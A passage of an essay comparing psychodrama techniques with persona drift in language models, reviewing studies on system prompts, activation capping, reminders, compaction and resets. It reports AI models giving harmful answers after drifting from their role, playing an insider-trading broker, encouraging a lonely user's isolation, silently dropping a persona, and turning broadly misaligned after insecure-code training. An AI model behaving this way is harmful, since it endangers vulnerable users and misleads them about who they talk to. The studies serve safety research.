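The model's best-known addition is the containing double, an auxiliary who speaks as "I", like any double, but stays beside the protagonist throughout. In much current practice, group members step up, say one sentence and sit down again. The Morenos generally kept one person in the part, so the constant presence is partly a return to an older habit, though its purpose is new. A classical double who sees clenched fists might say "I am so angry" to find out whether the protagonist is, and Karp went further by slamming her own fists on the table. A containing double might first take a breath, notice aloud that her hands have closed, look round the room, and only then wonder whether she is angry and with whom. If that is too much for the protagonist, the double may say, still speaking as her, that she needn't answer every question now and can let her hands tell the group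 just one thing.

*The Containing Double*, a Therapeutic Spiral Model training handout, sets out three steps for the double. First, the double reflects what the protagonist is experiencing, without exaggerating it. If the protagonist is starting to dissociate, the double might say "Oh I can feel myself floating to the ceiling and I'm scared." The double then adds a containing statement that she can take a breath and go as slowly as she needs to. Finally, the double anchors her in the present by referring to her feet on the floor and the other people around her. The therapist tells the protagonist beforehand to correct anything the double gets wrong, but a protagonist who is dissociating is in no state to do that.

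A second role, the body double, copies the protagonist's posture and movements and makes remarks that keep her aware of her own body. One person often plays both roles.

The word "containing" can mislead trainees, as Hudgins and Toscani admit. They compare the double to a vessel that can change size. The double should make it smaller for a protagonist who is overwhelmed by feeling, and larger for one who explains her marriage fluently but feels nothing, if necessary by breaking through her rationalisations. Under the handout's narrower rule, a containing double makes only supportive statements. A trainee who followed the handout alone could end up calming a woman who needed to feel more.

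### One woman and three sessions

Hudgins, Drucker and Metcalf published the main study of the containing double in 2000. It covered three sessions of individual therapy with a woman who had body memories, physical sensations left over from a trauma. In HealthyPlace's interview *Experiential Treatment for PTSD*, Hudgins dates the study to 2001 and describes it as a single case, a woman who was stuck in her weekly talk therapy. She reports a significant decrease in dissociation and general trauma symptoms. Neither the interview nor her later article with Toscani includes the scores.

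The claim could be true, since one person's scores can fall by more than chance would explain. But people often try a new treatment when they are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. The developer of the technique also ran the study, and the sessions were individual, so they can't show what a containing double does for a protagonist with ten people watching. In the same interview, Hudgins claims an 82 per cent success rate for weekend workshops, based on reports from clients and their therapists, but people who have just given up a weekend to a therapy tend to judge it favourably.

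There is little other research on the model. Giacomucci and Marquit (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Trauma-Focused Psychodrama in the Treatment of PTSD*, found only the study of individual sessions and one on a workshop for women in the armed forces. They added their own results from a trauma programme at an addiction hospital in Pennsylvania, which combined the Therapeutic Spiral Model with another trauma-focused form of psychodrama. The 86 patients attended about five sessions each, and their average PTSD score fell from 55.91 to 41.66 on a scale of 17 to 85.

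That is a large fall, but the patients were also getting the hospital's other treatment, and there was no control group. A bigger problem is that the results cover only 86 of the programme's 570 participants, about 15 per cent. Those who left the hospital earlier than planned never got the second questionnaire, and most of the rest didn't return it or filled it in wrongly. Anyone who left early because a session had overwhelmed her would be missing from the results.

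A later study at an inpatient addiction unit, *Psychodrama group psychotherapy as an effective treatment for PTSD and depression* (2025), reports average decreases of 45 per cent in PTSD and 69 per cent in depression among 60 patients. The results were similar whether patients had been protagonists, played supporting parts or watched. Perhaps watching helps as much as acting, or perhaps much of the improvement came from being in hospital and sober.

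### Flooding and blocking

Therapists who work this way worry mainly about flooding. They point out that a terrified person repeats what she did at the time, and Moreno's view that spontaneity falls as anxiety rises supports this. On this view, the supportive roles make spontaneity possible. Writers on the model go further and define those roles as spontaneity in action. That definition is unhelpful because it rules out the possibility that a director could prescribe too many of them.

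A more traditional director might worry that the double keeps the protagonist from finding a new response to an old situation, which is what Moreno wanted. A protagonist who hears a calm voice beside her say "I know I am safe" may only learn to repeat it. Hudgins and Toscani themselves describe the double's message that the client can take a step, and knows which one, as a "hypnotic suggestion". For women who grew up learning to keep quiet, finding their own words may matter more than being given good ones.

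The Romanian interviews give this worry some support. Erna valued role-play because it made her deal with the others, and Maria still said five years later that her most painful exercise had helped her. A more protective director might have spared her that exercise. But these accounts come from women who stayed to the end, and Bucuţă and colleagues still recommend beginning with work that builds up a woman's strength and leaving full psychodrama therapy until she is ready for it.

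Flooding is also easier to notice than blocking. Everyone in the room can see a woman sobbing on the floor, but a woman who is well contained and a woman who has dissociated may both stand quietly and answer politely. The forgotten scenes that first troubled Hudgins and Toscani suggest that the therapist could check by asking the protagonist, a week later, to recount her scene. If whole parts are missing, there was probably too little containment. If she remembers all of it, but only in the double's words, there may have been too much.

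## System prompts: how a language model is given a role and drifts from it

A containing double stays beside the protagonist for the whole scene, because the support she starts with may fail once the scene gets hard. Language models that play roles have a loosely similar problem, in that the effect of the instructions they get at the start often wears off as the conversation goes on.

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

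### The default assistant and the assigned role

Training gives a model its first role. In pre-training, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, which lets it continue the words of heroes, villains and programmers. In post-training, developers use selected conversations and human ratings to make it answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this as picking one character from an enormous cast and placing it "center stage". The assistant is the model's default persona, so someone who opens a chat and asks for a recipe gets an answer from that character without having to request it.

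A system prompt can assign another persona. For example, a shop might write that the model is Mia, a cheerful adviser on running shoes. Developers train models to prioritize such instructions over what users write later. According to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), this ranking is unreliable when some kinds of instructions conflict, but personas set in the system prompt still hold particularly well.

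The model then computes each reply from its whole context, which includes the system prompt, everything the user has written and its own earlier replies. It keeps no separate record of being Mia during the conversation. After an hour of chat, the paragraph about her may be one page in fifty. If a few replies have already failed to sound like her, the model computes its later replies from those as well.

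### Early studies of drift

Researchers noticed fairly early that language models drift from their assigned personas. In 2024, Li and colleagues had a Llama 2 model chat with a copy of itself and found significant drift from the system prompt within eight rounds. They suspected that attention decay was the cause. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it computes the next one, and the system prompt gets a smaller share of it as the text grows.

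Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, compared nine models by having pairs of models discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had used with human strangers. The larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona didn't reliably reduce drift.

A model's drift also depends on its conversation partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used system prompts to make models argue for or against a controversial policy over 20 turns. A model that debated a copy of itself settled into habits typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's habits. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

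### Finding the default persona inside a model

These studies looked at what models wrote. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the internal activity of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with another model's help, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then decided whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't play it.

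The researchers also recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each word. They averaged these over the replies to get a single point for each role in a space with thousands of dimensions. They found the default persona's point the same way, by asking the same questions without a system prompt or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

Next, they looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters like bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the next nine.

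The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations of all the fully played roles from those of the default assistant. This alone proves little, because the same subtraction would produce an axis for any role, such as a pirate. Better evidence is that the axis points in much the same direction as the one they had found from the roles alone. In the middle layer of each model, the similarity was above 0.71, where 1 would mean identical. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar subtraction but treats the result only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the one true direction of the assistant.

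Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects behaviour. They added to the model's activations or subtracted from them as it wrote. With a system prompt that made it a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed it further, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code.

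### Therapy, philosophy and coding

To see whether models leave the default persona without being pushed, the team simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, the user's emotional troubles, and the nature of AI. A more advanced model played the user, working from a short backstory and a topic. The model under test had no system prompt, so the experiment measured drift from the trained default and can't show how well the model would have kept an assigned role.

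The models stayed within the assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models, whichever of three different models played the user.

A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model already was, so the results only partly fit the idea of drift as a gradual loss of the role. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but it predicted very little about how far the reply would move from the one before (R² of 0.10). A therapy-like conversation may end far from the assistant role mainly because the user's messages become more intimate.

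The models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They moved away when users confided something painful, pressed them to describe their inner experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. In one conversation, Qwen went along when a user told it to be an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Ordinary questions about research and investing then brought it back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated trials, though it had answered earlier unethical questions every time.

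In a later experiment, reported in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers reran one of the Qwen conversations and held the model near the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. Its replies stayed there, but while it read the user's messages, the readings were nearly the same as in the run without this intervention. The researchers think the model uses the same axis to represent the user during those turns. If so, a reading on the axis doesn't always describe the model's own persona.

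Drift can lead to seriously harmful replies. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far away but the demon was much more harmful. In another simulated conversation, a lonely user grew attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged the user to withdraw from other people and failed to recognise a mental health emergency.

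The models drifted from the assistant role in these conversations because they took on the role of a permanent companion, which the user wanted. A professional therapist keeps some distance, so the drift is consistent with the finding that the assistant end of the axis brings out therapists and consultants, among other human types, in models before post-training.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, and found that many models changed how they talked about themselves. This limits the finding by Lu and colleagues that coding is safe, which came from a much weaker test of fifteen turns with a simulated programmer. The three models they tested were also well short of the most advanced at the time.

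### Holding the model near its default

The remedy that Lu and colleagues tested is called activation capping, although it works as a floor. While the model runs, the researchers measure how far its activations reach along the Assistant Axis. If the reading falls below a set threshold, they add back what is missing:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading and τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the formula adds 3 along the axis if the reading is 7 and changes nothing if the reading is 12. The team set the threshold at about the default assistant's average reading and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

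The researchers tried it on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona in order to extract harmful answers. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent (roughly 50 in Anthropic's summary for general readers), and the models' scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The researchers had picked this setting as the best of many they tried, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

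The 60 per cent figure also concerns deliberate attacks. The evidence on drift comes from a few conversations that the team replayed with the same user messages and the cap switched on. The capped Llama still expressed sympathy for the lonely user, but it suggested contact with other people and treated talk of suicide as a sign of serious distress. These examples are encouraging, but a real user would have answered the new replies differently. Ding and colleagues had less success with a related method. When they pushed Qwen back along the axis after a long coding session, the internal reading recovered but the behaviour didn't.

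### Reminders during the conversation

Few people who use a model can alter its activations, but anyone can add text. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of adding text when a model is losing its assigned persona. Such models tend to fall back on their defaults, as *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also reports.

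Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend. The researchers chose ADHD because its symptoms are well defined and show up in conversation. The persona prompt had a strong and a moderate version, both describing a student who loses focus, misplaces things and interrupts people. Each conversation had 28 messages. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the student on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

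One kind of reminder was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona, and another repeated the whole persona description. Each was given either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. For a third kind, a separate monitoring model read the latest messages and the symptom ratings and wrote a short instruction about whatever had slipped. Including a group that got no reminders, there were six conditions and 1,200 conversations.

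| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the loss of the role, but none stopped it. Giving reminders only after drift was detected had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. One likely reason is that the scores fell steeply at the start, so in many conversations the trigger went off almost at once and kept going off. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analyzed the strong and moderate versions separately.

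The tailored correction did best by a wide margin, but the 87 per cent figure overstates its effect because it covers only the decline after the second rating. The score still fell by nearly eight points over the conversation, and most of that must have happened before the first correction could take effect. The monitoring model also worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. Leins and colleagues admit that the corrections may therefore have raised the scores without helping the model keep to its role.

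The study also had no human comparison. A real student with ADHD might mention lost homework and wandering attention in the first few minutes and then spend a while on a funny story about a classmate. The judges saw only four messages at a time, so they would have scored that as a loss of symptoms. Ordinary changes of topic probably can't explain the whole fall from 27 to 8, but they may explain some of it.

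The reminders also wore off quickly. Each one stayed in the context only for the model's next reply. On the fixed schedule, the score stayed roughly level from one rating to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by about five points when none did. The five-point figure includes the steep early fall, so it overstates the contrast.

### The system prompt and the warm-up

Anthropic uses a theatre metaphor when it asks whether the assistant has "wandered off stage". Neither research team makes the comparison with psychodrama, which is an interpretation that nobody has tested.

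A system prompt and the opening of a psychodrama both establish who will be played and in what situation. The prompt for the student with ADHD names a character, describes the character's behavior, and sets the scene as a conversation with a good friend about a school day. Roy gives the group much the same information when he puts out the chairs for his boss's office and shows another member how the boss behaves.

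A psychodrama warm-up and a system prompt prepare a player for a role in different ways. Roy's group spends a good part of the session getting ready, and the director can see whether Roy is ready. A system prompt is given all at once, but its effect still varies, which is why Lu and colleagues needed a judge to distinguish full role-playing from partial. For example, a model told to be a lawyer might write that it was a language model that could provide legal assistance. The distinction between warm-up as a process and as a state applies here too, because the same prompt can leave one model fully in a role and another only partly in it.

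Consent is also different. Roy volunteered, agreed on a goal and could stop. A model can decline a role, as happened in some of the study's replies, but nobody negotiates the role with it beforehand. It is doubtful that consent means the same thing for a program, so this difference deserves little weight. A clearer difference is that the director stays in the room, whereas the person who wrote Mia's prompt usually isn't reading the conversation.

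The therapy-like conversations may resemble a warm-up more than the system prompt does. The user starts with something small, such as shaking hands in a pottery class, and moves step by step towards more painful subjects. This follows the Morenos' rule of going from the periphery to the centre. By the end, the model is playing a devoted companion, a role that nobody wrote down. But the comparison fits the user better than the model. People need time to get into a state, while the latest message accounted for much of the model's position, so a single intimate message might have moved it nearly as far.

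Psychodramatists worry that a player will keep a role after the scene, so they ask for an explicit exit, but language models tend to drop an assigned persona too early, without being told to. In the ADHD study, the models had stopped showing most of the student's symptoms while the friend was still asking about school.

### Whether a reminder does a director's work

The two-sentence reminder is closer to what a theatre prompter does when an actor forgets a line. A prompter knows the script and doesn't need to understand the scene. Repeating the whole persona is the same kind of help, like handing the actor the page again.

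The monitoring model comes closer to directing. It compares what has just happened with what the part requires and gives advice that fits the moment. For example, it might prompt the student to get distracted by something in the story he is telling now. Directors do this too. When John got stuck, his director switched to the scene with the seagull instead of repeating the instructions. This also fits the study's main lesson, that watching the conversation helped in deciding what to correct but not when.

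But the monitor is designed only to keep the student's symptoms close to the first rating. If the first few replies made the student a crude stereotype, the monitor would preserve it. Leins and colleagues write that "stability is not validity". A psychodrama director, by contrast, is supposed to care whether the role is helping the player and the group, and may decide to end it.

Capping can let a role continue while ruling out some of what the role might do. The capped Qwen still played the information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. This is a reasonable kind of containment, rather like letting a man play a violent father with a padded bat. Its weakness is that the threshold is the same for every conversation and can't take account of who the user is.

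Suppose a customer of the running-shoe shop tells Mia about his divorce, and then says he doesn't see the point of going on. Her replies grow more serious, and the monitor detects that she is no longer cheerful. Reminding her of her persona would be the wrong response. A psychodrama director would stop the scene, which none of the reminders that Leins and colleagues tested could do.

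## Conversation limits, compaction and resumed sessions: does a reset end a persona?

Nobody from the running-shoe shop is watching when a customer tells its chatbot, Mia, that he doesn't see the point of going on. A company can't put a psychodrama director in every chat, but it can limit how long a chat lasts or make the model start again with an empty context. Microsoft tried both in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

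### Bing's five turns

Microsoft limited Bing users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted users to start a new topic, and they clicked a broom icon to clear the context.

Microsoft added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that the limit would annoy few people, but they are not evidence that replies went wrong on the sixth turn. According to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, the company was surprised that some testers, who probably wanted more than a quick answer, chatted for up to two hours.

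By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, attributed the limit to "conversational drift", in which very long chats led to replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with Bing's intended tone. This is close to persona drift, though Microsoft was worried about Bing becoming less useful for search as well as changing character.

Microsoft soon raised the limit from five turns to six and put a turn counter and "stoplights" under each reply to show users how close they were to the limit. Later the limit rose from 20 turns to 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat gets chattier and expands image creator support in latest update*, and users could continue conversations that had reached the old limit. Microsoft then removed the limits on daily chats and on turns per conversation for business customers of its Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2024).

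The reopened conversations show that a length limit only prevents the next message and deletes nothing. Many current tools have no such limit and instead shorten the conversation's text when the context fills up.

### What stays in the context

A conversation can stop or restart in several ways, and each leaves the model with different text.

| Boundary | What goes | What the model can still see |
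|---|---|---|
| Limit on length | nothing, until somebody clears the context | everything, if the user can reopen the chat |
| Compaction | the original wording of older messages | a summary, and any recent messages and instruction files that the software keeps |
| Resumed session | nothing from the conversation, though some software drops the system prompt | the earlier messages |
| New conversation | the whole conversation | the system prompt and any stored memory |

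Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how compaction works for companies that build on Claude. Claude writes a summary that replaces the older messages. Developers can keep the last few messages word for word and write their own instructions for the summary. Anthropic recommends compaction partly because the quality of replies falls as a conversation grows, a problem Microsoft also complained about.

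Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, also restores some text after compaction. Anthropic says the tool re-reads up to five of the files it was working with and reloads the project's main instruction file. Rules that load only with particular files go into the summary with everything else. Claude Code therefore restores an instruction about tone in full if it is in the main file, but one typed into the chat survives only if the summary mentions it.

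Users can't always check what compaction kept. OpenAI encrypts the compacted text in its own service and says it isn't meant for people to read. In a psychodrama group, everyone can see a player take off the scarf that marked a role.

Even a new conversation may not start empty. Anthropic advises programmers to clear the context when they switch to unrelated work, because the old conversation takes up space needed for the next task's files. But Claude Code starts each session by loading the instruction file and its notes from earlier sessions. Microsoft, which had told people to clear Bing's context with the broom button, later planned to bring context from previous sessions into new conversations, according to ITPro's *Bing and Edge AI hits open preview*.

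Stored memory can therefore carry a persona across a reset. If a customer once asked Mia to talk like a pirate and the software saved this as a preference, she will still talk like a pirate next month. Claude Code users can at least open the notes and edit them.

### Measuring drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* is the most thorough test of whether compaction resets a model's manner. Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, a similar tool from OpenAI. The sessions contain 12,210 user turns and 169 compactions, which occurred in 42 of the sessions.

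The researchers questioned the model at many points without disturbing the work. Each time, they copied the context, told the model to set the coding task aside, asked one question, recorded the answer and threw the copy away. They used 25 questions, but the main results come from five about the model as a programmer, such as what its favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs.

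Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully the ordinary assistant). The team also asked the same questions after a stretch of meaningless filler, matched to the real session in length and number of turns. The measure of drift is the difference:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

For GPT-5-mini, for example, this was 2.63 − 1.98 = 0.65. Any long text might make a model's answers worse, so subtracting the filler's effect leaves the effect of the real work.

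The team first tested 23 models on a single Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is one action by the model, such as opening a file. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.83, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed near zero.

This drift is fairly mild. After filler, one model disclaimed any preference among programming languages, which scored 3, and after the real session it chose Python, which scored 0. Most programmers wouldn't mind the change. The scoring also assumes that a proper assistant denies having preferences, and some models don't do that even at the start. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues treat its stability as a major open question, but the low starting score may partly explain that stability.

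The numbers have two further problems. Claude wrote the assistant's side of that session, so the models from other companies may have been copying Claude's manner rather than losing their own. The result also depends on the judge. When the researchers put Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ran from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed more closely on which models drift more than others.

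The drift appeared early, which is surprising if one thinks of it as fatigue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 had about the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. A limit on conversation length would do little about this kind of drift unless the limit was very short. Microsoft may still have been right about Bing, whose testers were chatting rather than fixing code.

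### What compaction did, and what a reminder did

In the long session, the gaps of four Anthropic models rose after a compaction about as often as they fell. The average change over all 169 compactions was −0.03 (95 per cent interval −0.074 to 0.019). The team had decided before the analysis to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no real change, so they conclude that compaction neither resets drift nor makes it worse.

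That margin is wide, since the average gap in those sessions was only 0.165 and a compaction that removed nearly half of it would still count as no change. The data fit badly with compaction being a full reset, but they leave room for a partial effect.

Another of the team's results suggests why the drift survives compaction. When they gave the model a shuffled version of the real session, or a session from somebody else's project, its answers shifted about as much as they had after the real one. Apparently any real coding work in the context produces the shift, and a summary of a morning's debugging followed by five source files is still real coding work.

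A reminder did much better. The researchers inserted a short exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer a request with a single bare command. In a comparison on ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with no reminder and 2.91 with it. Giving the instruction twice, without the example, brought the score to 2.99. The effect did not decline over about 100 further messages. The reminders that Leins and colleagues tested wore off much sooner, but those reminders had to keep the model in an assigned character, whereas this one asked it to return to its trained default.

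The result is less impressive because scores also rose to around 2 when the inserted exchange was about something unrelated, such as converting kilometres to metres. This suggests that any short, tidy exchange pulls the model partway back. The reminder also nearly gave away the answers. For example, it included "You don't have aesthetic preferences" before the model was asked which code it finds most beautiful.

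The team also tested the reminder on a task it didn't cover, producing data in an exact format. Sonnet 5 got 82.1 per cent right without help, 90.2 per cent after the reminder and 89.4 per cent after the unit conversions. On this task, restating the persona added almost nothing to the effect of a fresh start with a clear example.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

The coding models kept the general frame of their system-level instructions but changed their manner. When asked directly who they were, they still mostly answered as an AI assistant. A personal agent called Paul failed differently, losing its persona even though its conversation survived.

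Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to his user through the messaging service Discord. Between messages, the software sent him "heartbeats", scheduled prompts to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a run of these, the user greeted him, and the model replied as if Paul were somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord. The user answered, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

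*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* traces the loss of the Paul persona to the software, which sent the persona's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. Every later message counted as a resumption. In one test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation stayed intact. The researcher had first suspected that repeated heartbeats wore the persona away, but it held in all 46 tests that kept it in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident.

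This accident let the researcher run an experiment that removed the instruction to be Paul but kept the record of the model acting as Paul. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then received the user's original greeting. A reply failed if the model referred to Paul as another person, denied being on Discord, or included the code word that Paul was supposed to send only in answer to a heartbeat.

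| Where the persona stood in the system prompt | What came before the greeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | a conversation with a person, rich in Paul's character | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Restored just before the greeting | heartbeats | 10 of 10 answered as Paul |

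All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate. So the record of a conversation can sustain a persona for a while, provided the latest part sounds like the persona. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the most recent message has a strong influence. But heartbeats, unlike human chat, are automatic and have no personality, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

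The most worrying results come from sessions that looked healthy. The researcher repeated the user's protest about Discord in the 37 failed sessions, and ordinary conversation returned in only 13. He then asked agents that had recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose system prompt still contained his persona. In another test, where the greeting left out Paul's name, none of the ten replies seemed odd, but when asked, all ten agents identified themselves as Claude.

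These counts depend on how one classifies the answers. No agent just said "I'm Paul". All 17 agents with the full system prompt said they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5. Of the 18 that had recovered, one said the same and the other 17 said they were Claude. Thirteen of those 17 didn't accept Paul as themselves, and four treated Paul as a role or a label. The researcher settled on a rule about which name comes first only after the coders had disagreed about such mixed answers. Under the original rule, 0 of the 18 recovered agents and 15 of the 17 with the full prompt counted as Paul, so the conclusion holds under both rules. But it rests on one model and one piece of software, and later versions of the software send the persona on every turn by default.

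The change is a problem, even though the program really is Claude, because the user didn't know about it. The study raises the case of health agents that accompany a patient for years, and a patient might tell Paul things they wouldn't tell a general assistant.

The two studies also seem to differ on where an instruction should go. In *ContextEcho*, a reminder worked slightly better in a recent message than in the system prompt (3.00 against 2.57 for Sonnet 4.5). For Paul, the system prompt determined almost everything. The reason may be that the coding models needed a small push towards their default, while Paul's persona had to keep the model away from it. This is a guess, because nobody has run both tests on the same model.

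### Leaving a role and losing it

In the usual de-roling sentence, Scott tells the protagonist that he is no longer her mother and gives his own name. An empty context removes every word the model wrote in the role, so nothing can carry over to the next conversation unless the software has stored something. No de-roling ritual for people removes nearly as much, and hardly anyone has tested whether those rituals work.

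A reset also removes everything else in the conversation. Ding and colleagues tested how well models chose the next command in a coding session when the context held either the real session or an unrelated one of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the real session gave an advantage of 0.32 in their score when the next job continued the same task, but only 0.02 when it didn't. These figures are rough because they come from seven and ten comparisons, but they make sense, since a programmer who clears a drifted assistant also clears the file names, the error messages and the fixes that failed. Psychodrama tries to avoid this loss, so that Roy stops freezing but keeps what he found out about his father.

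A reset also differs from de-roling, which changes how a player relates to a part he still remembers. Scott remembers playing the mother, so he can say during the sharing what it was like, and another player can ask to keep some of the self-love she has just played because she remembers it too. After a reset, the model can play Mia just as well from the same prompt, but it can't describe the last time, as if the group had replaced one player with another who had read the same instructions.

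Compaction is more like clearing the stage while the man who played Roy's father keeps talking in the father's voice. The summary might even help the persona continue. A psychodrama director would de-role an auxiliary before asking him to write up the session, but in Anthropic's system, Claude writes the summary with the conversation still in its context. If Claude's manner has shifted, the shift may affect what the summary keeps.

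Paul's resumed session had the opposite fault, because it lost the frame but kept the traces. Claude left the role without closing the scene or telling the user that the part was over. The user found out only because a reply happened to be strange. If he hadn't typed the name, he would probably have had a pleasant chat with Claude and thought it was Paul.

Restating the persona comes closest to de-roling, because it names the identity to resume and leaves the memory of the scene in place. It also has the same weakness, since a model can deny having preferences only because it was instructed to in the previous message, just as a person can say his own name by rote.

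The Paul study includes one small step towards closure. The researcher made sure that every session that had lost its persona received the user's correction rather than ending in that state. He took this precaution because, he says, his tests can't show whether a model experiences anything. The correction restored ordinary conversation in only about a third of cases.

### The user remembers

Closure in psychodrama is mainly for the people who go home afterward. In a chat, that is the user, who still remembers the whole exchange after the model's context is empty.

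Bing's stoplights dealt with a small part of this. A director also has to watch the time and tell the group when it is running out, and a person who can see that he has one turn left may decide not to start on something painful. But the counter measured only length, so a man choosing a hotel and a man who had just mentioned his divorce saw the same light, and each got a prompt to start a new topic when the turns ran out. The teachers' session ended in much the same way for Mary.

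A service could do more before clearing the context. The chatbot could drop the persona, say that it is a program that has been playing Mia, and ask what the customer wants to save. If he has said something alarming, it could also tell him how to reach a person. These steps would borrow from de-roling and from Blatner's re-entry, and would take two or three messages. But a lonely user might find it cold to hear, after his only good conversation that week, that Mia was a role. Psychodramatists can soften that moment because Scott, who played the mother, is still there after the role ends.

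The next visit can also be awkward, whether or not the software stored a memory of the last one. If it saved nothing, the customer comes back to a cheerful Mia who asks what distance he runs. If it saved a note about the divorce, she may bring it up when he only wants shoes. Mary could go back to the same teachers and learn what their clapping had meant. If the customer asks what Mia meant last week, the model will have at most a note to work from, and it may well make up an answer.

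## Framing a behaviour during training: inoculation prompting

However badly Mia's talk with the customer went, it didn't change the model playing her. A conversation adds to a model's context but doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes a reply. Training does change the weights, so if a role can become a model's lasting character, it will happen during training. A behaviour that a model practises in training can turn up in later conversations with anybody.

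In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts evoked a coding task.

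Training a model to play a role doesn't always change it this deeply. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Thucydides. It took on the new identity in 98.4 per cent of answers, but its internal representations of what is true didn't shift.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

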